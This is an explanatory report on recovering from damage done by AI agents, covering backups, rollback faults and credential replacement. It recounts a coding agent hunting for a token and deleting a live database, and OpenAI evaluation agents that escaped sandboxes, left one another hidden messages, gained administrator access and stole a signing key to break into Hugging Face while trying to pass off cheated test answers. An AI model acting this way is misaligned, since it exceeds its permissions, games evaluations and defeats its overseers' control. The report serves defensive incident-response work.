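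Soft delete hides data at once but destroys it only after a waiting period, so that people can undo the deletion. Railway already had a 48-hour wait for deletions made through its control panel, but not for the older route that the agent used. It has since added the wait there and delayed the deletion of backups too. Forty-eight hours is still short. PocketOS lost its data on a Friday afternoon, so the wait would have ended on Sunday afternoon. Crane noticed immediately and would have had plenty of time to undo the deletion, but a firm that discovered a missing archive on Monday morning would have been too late. Soft delete doesn't protect data that an agent overwrites, and it fails if the agent's permissions also let it permanently delete the hidden data before the wait ends.

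Narrow tokens limit the damage one mistake can do. A token confined to staging should not have been able to touch PocketOS's live data. But an agent can use any credentials it finds, and this agent searched for them. Railway offers agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens and leaves none on the computer's disk, but old tokens stay in old files until somebody revokes them. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev argues that limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

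Crane wants hosts to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, such as a text message to a person. Approval by a second person works only if that person can see what will be deleted. Grigorev was watching when Claude Code wrote that it would delete the duplicates through Terraform, and he let it continue because the reasoning sounded right. A colleague reading the same message would probably have agreed, but might have spotted the live database if shown the list of items to be deleted. Grigorev now reviews such lists himself and runs the commands by hand.

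On-screen warnings are a weaker safeguard than a second person's approval. Prisma, which makes database tools, finds that agents often bypass the warnings, helped by error messages that explain how. Requiring confirmation is also inconvenient for automated software releases, which have long relied on Railway carrying out requests immediately. A person would have to be on hand whenever a release deleted something.

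A restore test loads a backup to check that it works. Grigorev had never fully tested his backups before the incident, but his new routine is unusually thorough. Each night, one script builds a database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and another runs a simple query to check that the database responds. The scripts then switch the database off and keep it for a day as a spare. A broken backup therefore goes unnoticed for a day at most. Such a test might well have exposed TV4's failed backup in time.

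The query only counts rows, though, so a database full of wrong values would pass the check. The routine also deletes the previous day's spare every night, so one more automated process now has permission to delete databases.

### Attackers who delete backups on purpose

Ransomware attackers encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment for the key. A victim with a good backup has less reason to pay, so attackers target the backup. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations during 2025, reports that ransomware operators' main objective is now to prevent recovery, and that they attack backups, login systems and the software that manages virtual machines. In June 2024, according to ITWeb, attackers destroyed the backups of South Africa's National Health Laboratory Service during a public health crisis.

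An accidental deletion removes only the copies tied to the data, whereas an attacker searches for the others. PocketOS's agent fell between the two, since it did not target the backups but did search for a credential. Keeping a backup in an obscure place is therefore poor protection even against accidents. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) advises organisations to detach backup systems from their main login directory and to use immutable storage.

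Many ransomware victims can still restore their data. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) covers 2,158 organisations that suffered an attack in the previous year. Attackers encrypted data at 1,214 of them. Of those, 66% used backups to recover data, 48% paid the ransom (some did both), and 2% got nothing back. The use of backups rose from 54% a year earlier but remained below the 68% recorded in 2024 and the 73% in 2022.

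Recovery is also often incomplete. In a survey by Veeam, which sells backup software, 40% of organisations that had raised their security budgets recovered fully, compared with 16% of the rest, according to the company's release on Al Bawaba. Organisations that raised their budgets may differ in other ways, so the gap does not show that the extra money improved recovery.

Sources disagree even on whether recovery from backup is becoming more common. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the security company Unit 42, in which the share of victims able to restore from backup rose from 11% in 2022 to 28% in 2023 and nearly half in 2024. Sophos's figures fell slightly in its reports for those years. Part of the difference may be that victims who can restore their own data have less need to call in investigators. Bocada's *In A Ransomware Attack,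 Your Backups Are The Target* (2026) cites a survey in which attackers targeted backups in 96% of attacks, but that figure counts attempts, and the Sophos results suggest that many fail.

### Why the published cases give no rate

No survey of this kind exists for agents. The known cases are the ones that somebody chose to publish, and a deletion that staff quickly reverse rarely makes the news. Chandler cites 698 cases of AI systems taking covert, deceptive or unrequested actions, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience collected between October 2025 and March 2026. That count covers far more than deletions, and nobody can turn it into a rate without knowing how many tasks agents carried out in those months.

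The details in such collections can be wrong as well. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor with AI-generated entries. Its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists all the backups as deleted and leaves out the recovery. Its entry on DataTalks.Club, *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data*, also omits the restoration. Anyone counting permanent losses from these entries would count two, although neither loss was permanent. Prada's article on the television series gives TV4's explanation under the headline but the story of the rogue agent in the text.

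The bias may also run the other way and make recovery look more likely than it is, since PocketOS, DataTalks.Club and Replit's customer all got their data back. Crane's post drew a large audience and the attention of Railway's chief executive. A customer without an audience might have waited longer or given up. Firms that lose everything may prefer not to tell their customers.

Hosting companies are better placed to calculate a rate. Railway could record how many deletions agents request, what share of them customers ask to undo, and what share of those it restores. With those figures from a few large hosts, a firm could estimate how often an agent's deletion becomes permanent.

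## Undoing what an agent did

Restoring PocketOS's old database changed nothing at the payment company, which kept billing customers who were missing from the restored database. The same problem arises whenever an agent has acted outside the system that people restore. Besides editing files, it may have sent messages, moved money, changed who can open a folder, or written notes to its own memory that guide its later work.

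*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into its context, meaning the instructions and results it is working from, and the outside world. People can always roll the context back to an earlier point, but they can only partly restore the outside world. Rolling back only the context can make matters worse, because the agent loses its record of effects that still exist and may produce them again.

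### Four kinds of action

The table sorts actions by how people can undo them, with examples from the invented booking firm.

| Kind | How people undo it | Example | What they need beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Put back the earlier state | The agent overwrites a price list | A copy of the old list |
| Compensable | Take a compensating action, a new action that offsets the effect | The agent charges a dentist twice | A record of both charges and authority to refund one |
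| Pausable | Cancel it before it takes effect | The agent schedules a newsletter for tomorrow | Someone who checks the queue tonight |
| Irreversible | Nothing undoes it | The agent emails one dentist's patient list to another | Approval before the email goes out |

An action can move from one kind to another. An email is pausable while it waits in the outbox and irreversible once somebody has read it. Soft delete makes a deletion pausable. Staff can withdraw access to a folder in seconds, but this doesn't undo the disclosure of anything a person has already read there.

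Compensation often doesn't reverse all of an action's effects. A refund returns the money but not the overdraft fee the customer paid in the meantime. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) puts partly compensable actions in a separate category. It recommends that organisations classify actions when they write their policies and require explicit authorisation for any that cannot be compensated.

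The idea comes from database research, where Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga in 1987. A saga is a long transaction split into small steps, each paired with a compensating action that offsets it. If step four fails, the system runs the compensating actions for steps three, two and one. A programmer can write these pairs in advance for a fixed process, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. The SagaLLM system has a language model work out the compensating actions, and *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that the model may invent details, such as the inputs for a compensating request. Another system, STRATUS, keeps a list of executed actions for a separate undo agent to reverse, according to *POLAR* (2026).

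*Agent libOS* (2026) treats any compensation as a new action that needs its own authorisation. This is prudent because an agent that mishandled refunds may also mishandle the charges meant to correct them. Compensation gets harder when several agents work at once. If one agent moves an appointment and another gives the freed slot to a new patient, moving the appointment back double-books the dentist.

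### Five steps around an action

A careful system surrounds each action that changes something with the same procedure:

1. Record the intended action and give it an identifier.
2. Save the state that the action will change.
3. Act.
4. Check the result with the service that carried out the action.
5. Commit, which means marking the action as complete, or roll back. If the effect lies outside the system, compensate for it.

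Databases have long done this for their own contents. It is harder when the action is a request to another company, such as a payment, because the reply can get lost. The agent then receives an error even though the payment may have gone through. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) stresses that an error message does not prove that an action had no effect. The record therefore needs an entry for "sent, outcome unknown" as well as "done" and "not done". After a crash, the system should look up every unknown outcome before it does anything else.

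In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a system records only that an action is complete. They built 96 workflows that made a payment, sent a message or changed a resource, and interrupted each one between the action and the record of it. When the system recorded completion after acting, recovery failed in 90 workflows, because the agent could repeat an action that had already happened. When it recorded completion before acting, recovery failed in 93, because the agent could skip an action that had never happened. Changing the order therefore does not solve the problem. The figures don't measure how often such failures occur in practice, because the interruption always came at the worst moment.

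A better remedy is to make requests idempotent, meaning that a request has the same effect however many times it arrives. The receiving service usually does this by remembering each request's identifier and ignoring repeats. The sender's records cannot replace that check, because a rollback may erase them.

### A refund run restored midway

Suppose the booking firm has overcharged 40 dentists by 60 dollars each. The agent sends the refunds one at a time through a payment company and emails each dentist. The server saves its state at 10:00, after refund 10. At 10:15, after refund 25, the owner notices a mistake in the emails and revokes the agent's permission to issue refunds. A colleague who has heard only about the emails restores the server to its 10:00 state, corrects the text and restarts the agent.

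| | 10:00 | 10:15 | After the restoration | When the agent finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds in the firm's records | 10 | 25 | 10 | 40 |
| Refunds the payment company has made | 10 | 25 | 25 | 55 |
| Agent's permission to issue refunds | Active | Revoked | Active | Active |

The agent resumes at refund 11, so refunds 11 to 25 go out twice. Fifteen dentists receive 120 dollars instead of 60, which costs the firm 900 dollars. The firm's records look correct because they list 40 dentists and 40 refunds. The agent could continue because the list of permissions was in the database that the colleague restored, which also reversed the owner's decision. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, warns that recovery can cause both errors.

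The duplicate payments would not have happened if each refund had carried an identifier that the payment company checked. Ding and colleagues point out that an agent may phrase its request slightly differently after it is restored, so the service treats the request as new. Ordinary software, not the model, should therefore build the identifier from the invoice number. The firm should also find out how long the payment company keeps identifiers.

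To keep the permission revoked, the firm could store its revocations outside the database and reapply them before restarting the agent. It would be simpler to start every restored system with the agent's permissions off, so that a person has to turn them on again. The same precaution prevents an old backup from reactivating a former employee's account.

Once the duplicates have gone out, staff can find them by comparing the payment company's list with the invoices. They can deduct 60 dollars from each affected dentist's next bill, but they would have to ask any dentist who has since left to return the money.

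A rollback can also leave behind something that nobody tracks. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that obtains a new credential and crashes before recording it. After the rollback, the agent requests and uses another one. The first credential still works, but nobody knows to revoke it. Staff can find such leftovers by checking what each outside service has issued since the state was saved.

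### Rollback failures in five agent systems

Wu and colleagues also tested the rollback functions of five systems for building or running agents. They ran 347 benchmark tasks on each system (1,735 runs in all), restored every run to a randomly chosen saved state, and looked for five faults.

| Fault after the rollback | Share of runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The saved state left out something the agent needed | 67.2% | The agent's notes record a checked settings file, but the file has gone back to its original template |
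| Restored parts came from different moments | 28.2% | The conversation includes test results for a repair that the restored files lack |
| The outside world had changed | 11.4% | The agent sends documents to someone who has left the organisation |
| Repeated steps turned out differently | 67.7% | A random selection of tests misses a defect that an earlier selection caught |
| The agent had no record of an outside effect | 2.3% | The agent pays an invoice again |

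The results depended largely on what each system saved. LangGraph and CrewAI save the conversation and the progress of the work but not the files, and they left out something the agent needed in 300 and 328 of their 347 runs, respectively. Hermes and Cline save the files, but in about 70% of their runs the restored files and the conversation came from different moments. E2B saves a whole virtual machine, including its memory, and had neither fault, but half of its runs took a different course when repeated, and in 16% the outside world had changed.

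These rates measure exposure more than damage, because Wu and colleagues counted a fault whenever it touched something that could alter the task's result. But attackers could exploit these faults. When Wu and colleagues built attacks from a sample of 30, all of them worked. The 2.3% figure would be a poor guide for the booking firm, because few of the benchmark tasks involved outside services, and an agent that issues refunds uses them constantly.

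### AIR and Parallax

In *AIR*, a proposal for agents that repair their own mistakes, an agent checks the rules for a tool after using it. Each rule describes in plain language what counts as an incident and how to repair it. After a repair, the agent drafts a new rule to block similar plans in future. In one test, an agent in a simulated household poured coffee over a television that was switched on. The rule for this incident was to switch the television off and then clean up the liquid.

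Agents running on GPT-5 repaired 92% of household incidents when they followed a written rule and 81% when they had to devise the repair themselves. For agents using a web browser, the figures were 98% and 77%. The 98% counts only the incidents that the agent noticed, which were 44 of 47. It repaired 43 of them, or 91% of the total. Checking the rules made safe tasks take about 1.4 times as long.

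For coding agents, this approach can often only prevent an incident from happening again. *AIR* lists repair as not applicable in 18 of 25 categories of incident, including deleting sensitive files and posting them online, because nobody could reverse the effect. Over three rounds of the same 100 coding tasks, the new rules cut the number of incidents from 54 to 6 and then to none, but they could not recover a file lost in the first round. When GPT-5 wrote the rules, some of them required the agent to restore a deleted file, which was impossible.

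An agent's deletion can be undone if a copy was saved beforehand. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a design in which the agent can only propose actions, and a separate program checks them and carries them out. Before that program deletes or overwrites a file, or changes a setting, it saves a snapshot that the agent cannot alter. A user can then restore the earlier state with one command.

By default, the program keeps 100 snapshots for up to 30 days. That may be too few for a runaway agent. At the speed alleged in the Claude Code incident, a program that took one snapshot per file would reach the 100-snapshot limit in under a quarter of a second and start discarding the earliest snapshots.

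In Fokou's tests of prevention, the program blocked 277 of 280 harmful actions and none of 50 legitimate ones. At its strictest setting, it blocked all 280 harmful actions but also 18 of the 50 legitimate ones. Fokou reports no test of restoring anything from the snapshots, and acknowledges that snapshots cannot reverse an email or a request to another company. For such actions, *PARALLAX* recommends human approval in advance.

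Few designs go even this far. Ding and colleagues found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed, or 6%, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. They searched specifically for work on rollback and related controls, so a poorly targeted search is unlikely to explain the low count, though they do not claim the count is complete. The 27 include works that only correct a stored fact or back out of a half-finished task, so even fewer designs undo an effect in the outside world.

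Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, found a similar imbalance in 63 public papers and documents about agents. Records of what the agent did were clearly visible in 37 of them, while means of recovery were clearly visible in 2. Companies may have recovery tools that they do not describe in public. They have a use for such tools, since Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of enterprises in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action.

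### Saved states that carry the fault

A rollback helps only if the saved state is free of the fault. Suppose the booking firm's agent wrongly records in its memory on Monday that refunds under 100 dollars need no approval, and the wrong refunds begin on Thursday. If staff restore Wednesday's state, they restore the false record too. They need to find out when the fault entered the system, which may be long before anyone noticed a symptom.

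Deleting the note may not be enough, because the agent may have copied its content into a summary, a search index or a saved routine. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on repairing such copies. They observe that one success is enough to prove that an attack works, but a recovery has to cover every place where the bad information could become active again. If the firm cannot trace the copies, it may have to discard everything the agent has learned since Monday. Staff can check that this deletion is complete, although it also removes useful notes.

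Old memory must also work with the current software. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends that staff test the rollback procedure in advance, with the earlier settings, tool versions and memory format saved together. Lonkar has not tried the framework on a real agent, but the advice follows ordinary practice for software releases.

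Approvals can outlast the circumstances that justified them. In one demonstration by Wu and colleagues, an agent paid an invoice twice on a single approval, because the state restored by a rollback included the approval but not the payment. In another, a rollback returned the files to an infected version, but the agent kept the result of a security check on the cleaned version and released the infected code as verified. An approval is safer if it names one action, one amount and one version of a file, and if the system records its use somewhere a rollback does not change. Ding and colleagues describe a design that rechecks the conditions just before a delayed action and blocks the action if they have changed.

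Loose wording causes similar trouble. Wu and colleagues counted 1,357 phrases, such as "now" and "current state", that made a saved state depend on outside conditions. An agent told to refund everyone charged "today" will refund different customers if it resumes after midnight, so the saved instruction should give the date.

### Copying the evidence first

Restoring a system overwrites its current state, which may hold the only full account of what went wrong. At 10:15 the booking firm's server held a list of refunds 11 to 25 and the emails that went with them. The colleague erased that list by restoring the server. The payment company still had its record of the payments, but the firm had lost the agent's context, which could have shown how the mistake got into the emails. Copying the disk first would have preserved both the list and the context.

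Automatic repairs can destroy evidence in the same way. One sample rule in *AIR* has the agent delete a fraudulent email from the inbox, and another has it delete an exposed copy of a sensitive file. Both actions limit the harm, but afterwards staff cannot examine the email or see exactly what the file exposed. Moving the email or file to a locked folder would limit the harm nearly as well and preserve the evidence.

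The copy should include the agent's context and memory, its pending requests, the list of permissions, and the older saved states, which may soon expire. Hermes, for example, keeps at most 20 saved states per project by default. The agent must not be able to reach the copy, and few people should have access to it, since it may contain customers' data. Copying takes time, so if the agent is still paying out money, staff should stop it first.

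### When snapshots and approvals are worth the cost

Suppose an agent takes 400 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one. Approving all of them takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. If 12 of the actions are hard to reverse, approving only those takes six minutes. Saving attention matters even more than saving time. Shi and DiFranzo argue that constant requests lead to fatigue and superficial consent, and that people should focus on consequential actions that are hard to reverse, cases of high uncertainty, and actions that affect others. The request must also come before the action, because approving a payment that has already gone out achieves nothing.

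*PARALLAX* limits how many requests a person receives and treats a request as refused if it goes unanswered for five minutes. This works for refunds, which can wait until morning, but less well for an urgent repair at night, because the agent would have to wait until someone woke up.

Snapshots use storage and computing time but little human attention, which is a good reason to take them before every deletion or overwrite. However, Hermes leaves out any file over 10 megabytes by default, which would probably exclude the booking firm's database. Saving the whole machine covers more but uses more storage and computing time. The firm could take small snapshots before routine changes and save the whole machine before a large job such as the refund run.

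The main objection to requiring approval only for hard-to-reverse actions is that someone has to classify the actions correctly. A wrong price list is easy to fix until the agent sends out 400 invoices based on it. A $60 refund may seem too small to need approval, but a hundred of them cost $6,000. A limit on the total helps, such as requiring the agent to stop for approval after 20 refunds. Unclassified actions should count as irreversible until someone has reviewed them.

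A delay can often replace an approval. If the payment company had held each of the booking firm's refunds for half an hour, then when the mistake was discovered at 10:15, the owner could have cancelled every refund issued since 9:45. The dentists would have waited a little longer for their money, and nobody would have had to approve 40 refunds one by one.

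## Agents that hold administrator access

The booking firm's owner stopped the refunds by revoking the agent's permission to issue them, which worked until a colleague restored the old permissions by mistake. An agent with administrator access could have restored the permissions itself or deleted the owner's account.

Someone with administrator access can create other accounts and keep using them after staff revoke the original credential. They can also change the controls that should contain them, such as the rule that keeps a test machine off the internet. When someone misuses ordinary access, staff can look up what the credential allowed and check those things, but after a misuse of administrator access, staff have to treat everything in the system as possibly altered, including the list of accounts they would check first.

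### Signing keys

People usually respond to a break-in by changing passwords. This does little against an intruder who holds a signing key.

When someone logs in, the login service gives them a token, a short statement such as "this is Anna, an administrator, until noon". The service signs the token with its secret signing key, which adds a mark that nobody can produce without the key. Other services check the mark and the expiry time, then let Anna in without her password.

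Anyone who copies the key can write such statements for any name, with any permissions and any expiry time. Changing every password in the company does not affect a forged token, because the token does not involve a password. Revoking the token achieves little, because whoever has the key can immediately make another. The table shows which kinds of access each repair ends.

| Repair | Stolen password | Stolen token | Account the intruder created | Stolen signing key |
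|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff change their passwords | Ends it | Often leaves it working | No effect | No effect |
| Revoke all current tokens | No effect | Ends it | No effect | No effect |
| Delete unknown accounts | No effect | No effect | Ends it | No effect |
| Replace the signing key and reject the old one | No effect | Ends it, if the old key signed it | No effect | Ends it |

Replacing the signing key also invalidates every legitimate token. Everyone has to log in again, and programs that rely on long-lived tokens stop working until someone supplies new ones. Staff therefore have a reason to delay replacing the key, but noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* points out that one stolen signing key can be worth more to an intruder than a thousand stolen tokens.

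### The evaluation at OpenAI and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained administrator access to some of its research systems and to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The test, ExploitGym, measured how well the models could attack software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must find a weakness in a program and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. Of these tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it runs such evaluations before a release to decide what safeguards a model needs, and that it turns some safeguards off to measure the model's full ability. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

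The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments without direct internet access. They could all reach Artifactory, a shared package server from which they installed software, and many used the same credential for it. In May, agents began leaving one another messages on this server and using it to reach the internet.

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the package server and create two administrator accounts | |
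| 5–6 July | Responders take the server offline and rebuild it | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server | |
| 11–13 July | Agents steal the rebuilt server's signing key (13 July) | Agents run commands on 41 production machines, gain administrator access and copy four private code repositories |
| 16 July | | The company discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | A different model regains administrator access; an alert starts an investigation | |
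| 20 July | Responders remove 22 administrator accounts and link the two incidents | Staff confirm that they had already replaced two stolen credentials |

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine why the agents did this. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) says the two organisations found that about 700 agents took part in the attack, mainly to learn how ExploitGym scored their work. The agents could already produce the hidden answers by cheating and wanted to pass them off as honest work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the effort was pointless, because the company's scoring program never made the check the agents were worried about.

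The agents also took credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. OpenAI reports that they had administrator-level access to one cluster (a group of computers that staff manage as one) and a privileged foothold in another, but Delinea's *Every credential was a read* quotes Hugging Face's statement that one stolen credential was "cluster-admin everywhere". Both can be true if OpenAI described what the agents did and Hugging Face described what the credential allowed. Hugging Face's description matters more for the repair, because staff have to check everything the credential could open.

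Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, using an AI model that sorts security alerts. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model had powered the attack. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

OpenAI's investigation began separately on 19 July, with an alert about unusual use of the package server's credentials. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. It had already done so, and OpenAI realised from the reply that the two companies were investigating the same incident, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

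METR and Redwood Research examined only the period from 7 to 13 July, so the accounts of the first repair and of the re-entry on 19 July come from OpenAI alone. These accounts are easier to believe because neither makes the company look good.

### A rebuild that lasted two days

The agents' activity overloaded the package server, which failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an administrator account that no employee had created. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By 01:16 UTC on 6 July, the rebuilt server was running, and responders had removed the shared credential from new work and blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators. They also reported the flaw to the server's maker.

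OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Agents used the rebuilt server to reach the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after it came online, and they had a new message board by that afternoon.

Responders had closed the flaw they knew about, but the agents found others. OpenAI had put the new server in the same position as the old one, within reach of both the agents and the internet, and the agents had the same tasks as before, some of them possibly unsolvable.

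Part of the fault may have been in the research model. OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet, and later found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more common over one of the training runs. Rebuilding the server erased the agents' messages but could not remove anything the model had learned. The people leading the response did not know how significant the messages were, although another team had seen some in late May.

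In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) regards the incident as an ordinary security failure, in which supposedly isolated agents shared a component with network access. This is a fair account of the cause, and better isolation could have prevented both break-ins. The repair was less ordinary, because a company whose own agents are the intruders may restart them just by resuming work, which does not normally happen with an outside attacker.

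### A signing key left behind

On 13 July, agents stole the signing key of the rebuilt package server and used it to forge an administrator's credential. Nobody at OpenAI noticed, so the key stayed in use.

Six days later, agents based on a different research model and working on a separate evaluation found the key material and the code for using it in a part of the server's storage that required no login. Both were left over from the earlier activity. The agents forged a new administrator credential, which the server accepted, so they did not have to break in again.

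This kind of re-entry defeats several sensible repairs. OpenAI observes that the agents did not need to keep a hidden program running, because they could make new credentials at any time. A search for malicious programs could therefore have missed their access. Deleting their accounts would have helped only until they forged another token. Shutting down the model that stole the key would not have been enough either, because a different model used it.

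The agents then quickly gained more access. The first alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. At 14:43, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from a cloud store, including master keys for the package server and credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. At 16:48 an agent created another administrator account. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37 and deleted that account at 00:55 the next morning, about eight hours after the agent created it.

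The second repair went much further than the first. In the early hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They reinstalled the machines they knew the agents had compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, its management system, the database and the storage. They later removed the package server from that research environment. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that every job using the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July staff found one more saved version still running. OpenAI's report of 26 August lists no further re-entry.

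### Cleaning or rebuilding

To clean a system, staff must find every change the intruder made. They can rebuild it without finding those changes, which is a great advantage when the intruder had administrator access. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*. The agents had scattered code from the evaluation across its machines, and staff struggled to tell it from real attack tools, so they rebuilt any machine they had doubts about. The measures that worked, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), included replacing machines instead of repairing them and replacing credentials in bulk.

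A rebuild, like a rollback, needs a clean copy to start from. At OpenAI, agents had replaced a trusted software image on the package server with their own, and they would have controlled any test machine that started from it. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine had. At Hugging Face, the agents had gained write access to source code, so staff checked the company's published software and found no tampering. Such checks need a record of what the software should contain, stored where the intruder could not have edited it.

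### When the rightful operators lose access

Removing access too freely is also dangerous. On 19 May 2026, an automated process at Google Cloud wrongly suspended the account of Railway, the hosting company that PocketOS had used. Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) describes what followed.

Railway's monitoring raised an alarm at 22:10 UTC, and by 22:19 engineers had identified the cause. They filed an urgent request and contacted their account manager at Google. Google restored access to the account at 22:29, seven minutes after the request, but the servers were still switched off and the disks were inaccessible. All the disks were back by 23:54, but the network did not carry traffic until 01:38. Railway's customers could not open its control panel until 02:55, and the outage lasted about eight hours.

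Railway also ran customers' programs on its own hardware and at AWS, and those machines never stopped. But the equipment that directed visitors to them got its list of routes from a service at Google. It used a stored copy until that began to expire at 22:35, and eventually customers' programs became unreachable in every region. During the recovery, Railway sent so many requests at once to the code-hosting company GitHub that GitHub began limiting them, which kept some customers from logging back in.

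Railway plans to spread its main database across several suppliers and use Google only as a backup. Google had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ (2026) covered it, and nothing indicates that an AI agent was involved. After a company in Railway's position regains its account, it may still have to repair each layer beneath the account separately.

A clear public case of an agent locking out its own operators is hard to find. The closest event happened at OpenAI on 19 July, when an agent stopped one of the evaluation's control sessions and replaced it with its own. Ten minutes later, it took over the connections to its test machine. Responders began shutting down the evaluation 37 minutes after that, and OpenAI does not report that the agent's session hindered them.

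The agents had full control of a cluster, so they probably could have removed some people's access that afternoon. But they were trying to pass a test, and locking people out would not have helped. An agent with a different task might have a reason to do it. The booking firm's agent removed staff accounts because they looked unused, and an agent told to tighten security might remove an administrator whose late-night logins looked suspicious.

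### Narrow credentials and separate identities

The booking firm's agent needs to restart services and install updates, but not to manage accounts or delete backups. If a job requires more access, a person can approve a credential that covers only that job and expires after 30 minutes. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends narrow permissions and short-lived credentials for much the same reason, and says the involvement of AI does not change this advice.

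Limiting what a credential allows works only if the software enforces the limits. OpenAI's agents shared a credential for installing packages, but flaws in the server let them turn it into administrator access. Making credentials expire quickly doesn't stop an agent that can renew its credential or forge a new one with a stolen signing key. At OpenAI, the rebuilt server had also issued some access tokens that lasted a year.

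The system that issues credentials needs the tightest limits. At Hugging Face, the credential that gave access to many clusters belonged to a tool for managing that access. The company had mistakenly given the tool too many permissions.

Each agent should also have its own identity. When many agents share one credential, staff cannot revoke it for one without interrupting the rest, and they may not be able to tell which agent did what. IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) recommends treating agents as privileged identities with hard limits on what they can do on their own. Separate identities help less once an agent can create new ones. The booking firm could keep a paper list of its administrator accounts and have an outside service compare it with the system's list every night. At OpenAI, this comparison might have exposed the accounts that agents created on 26 June, nine days before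 responders found signs of the break-in. An agent with administrator access could falsify the system's list, so the outside service should also try an action that only a genuine administrator can perform.

Decoy credentials can reveal an agent that goes looking for more access. They look real but open nothing, and any attempt to use one raises an alarm. SANS, a security training organisation, recommends using them widely because agents cannot easily tell decoys from real credentials. PocketOS's agent might well have tried a decoy before it found the working token. However, an agent that finds a real credential first will not set off the alarm.

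### Keeping keys out of reach

A signing key is safer in a hardware security module, a device that signs tokens on request but never releases the key. An intruder who controls the login service can still use the device to sign forged tokens, but they cannot copy the key, so another agent could not find it in storage a week later. Staff still have to revoke any tokens the intruder obtained, and the forged ones may be hard to tell from legitimate ones.

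Other secrets, such as database passwords, must be read out of storage to be used. Many companies keep them in one central store, which makes them easier to replace and keeps them out of forgotten files. But if the store's permissions are too broad, an intruder can get every secret at once, as with the 956 secrets at OpenAI. The booking firm could divide its store so that the agent can read only the two or three passwords it uses, and keep the keys to the backups and the monitoring service somewhere else.

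### Emergency accounts

The booking firm's emergency account has to keep working whatever the agent does, and even if the normal login system fails. It should therefore be the account that controls the firm's contract with the hosting company, rather than an account on the servers the agent manages. The owner could protect it with a long password and a physical security key, kept in a safe, and give a second key to a colleague. Both of them should get a message whenever the account is used.

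The account is itself a risk, because anyone who steals it gets administrator access that never expires. Because it is rarely used, it can also stop working without anyone noticing, for example when the colleague leaves or the hosting company changes its login rules. The firm should log in with it every three months and carry out one harmless task, since the login can work even if the account lacks a permission it needs.

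When Google suspended Railway's account, it helped that Railway's engineers could contact a person at Google directly. An emergency account would not have helped, because the suspension applied to everything under Railway's Google account. Small customers seldom have such a contact, and the booking firm needed two days to prove who its owner was. The firm should ask the hosting company in advance what proof it accepts and whom to call at night. If the wait is long, the firm can reopen from its copy at the second supplier.

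### Replacing every credential

After a serious break-in, it is safest to assume that the intruder copied every secret within reach. Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew the agents had touched, then began replacing others as a precaution. Replacing every secret correctly is hard. If staff have 956 secrets to replace and an independent 99.9% chance of getting each one right, the chance that they get them all right is 0.999 to the power of 956, or about 38%. At 99.5% for each secret, it falls below 1%.

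Greater care alone will not solve this, so staff need a final check. After the credentials are replaced, a program can try every old one and list those that still work. It can only try credentials on the inventory, so a firm with 30 secrets to track has a much easier job than one with 956. Some credentials are for other companies' systems, and only those companies can revoke them. OpenAI, for example, had to ask Hugging Face to revoke credentials.

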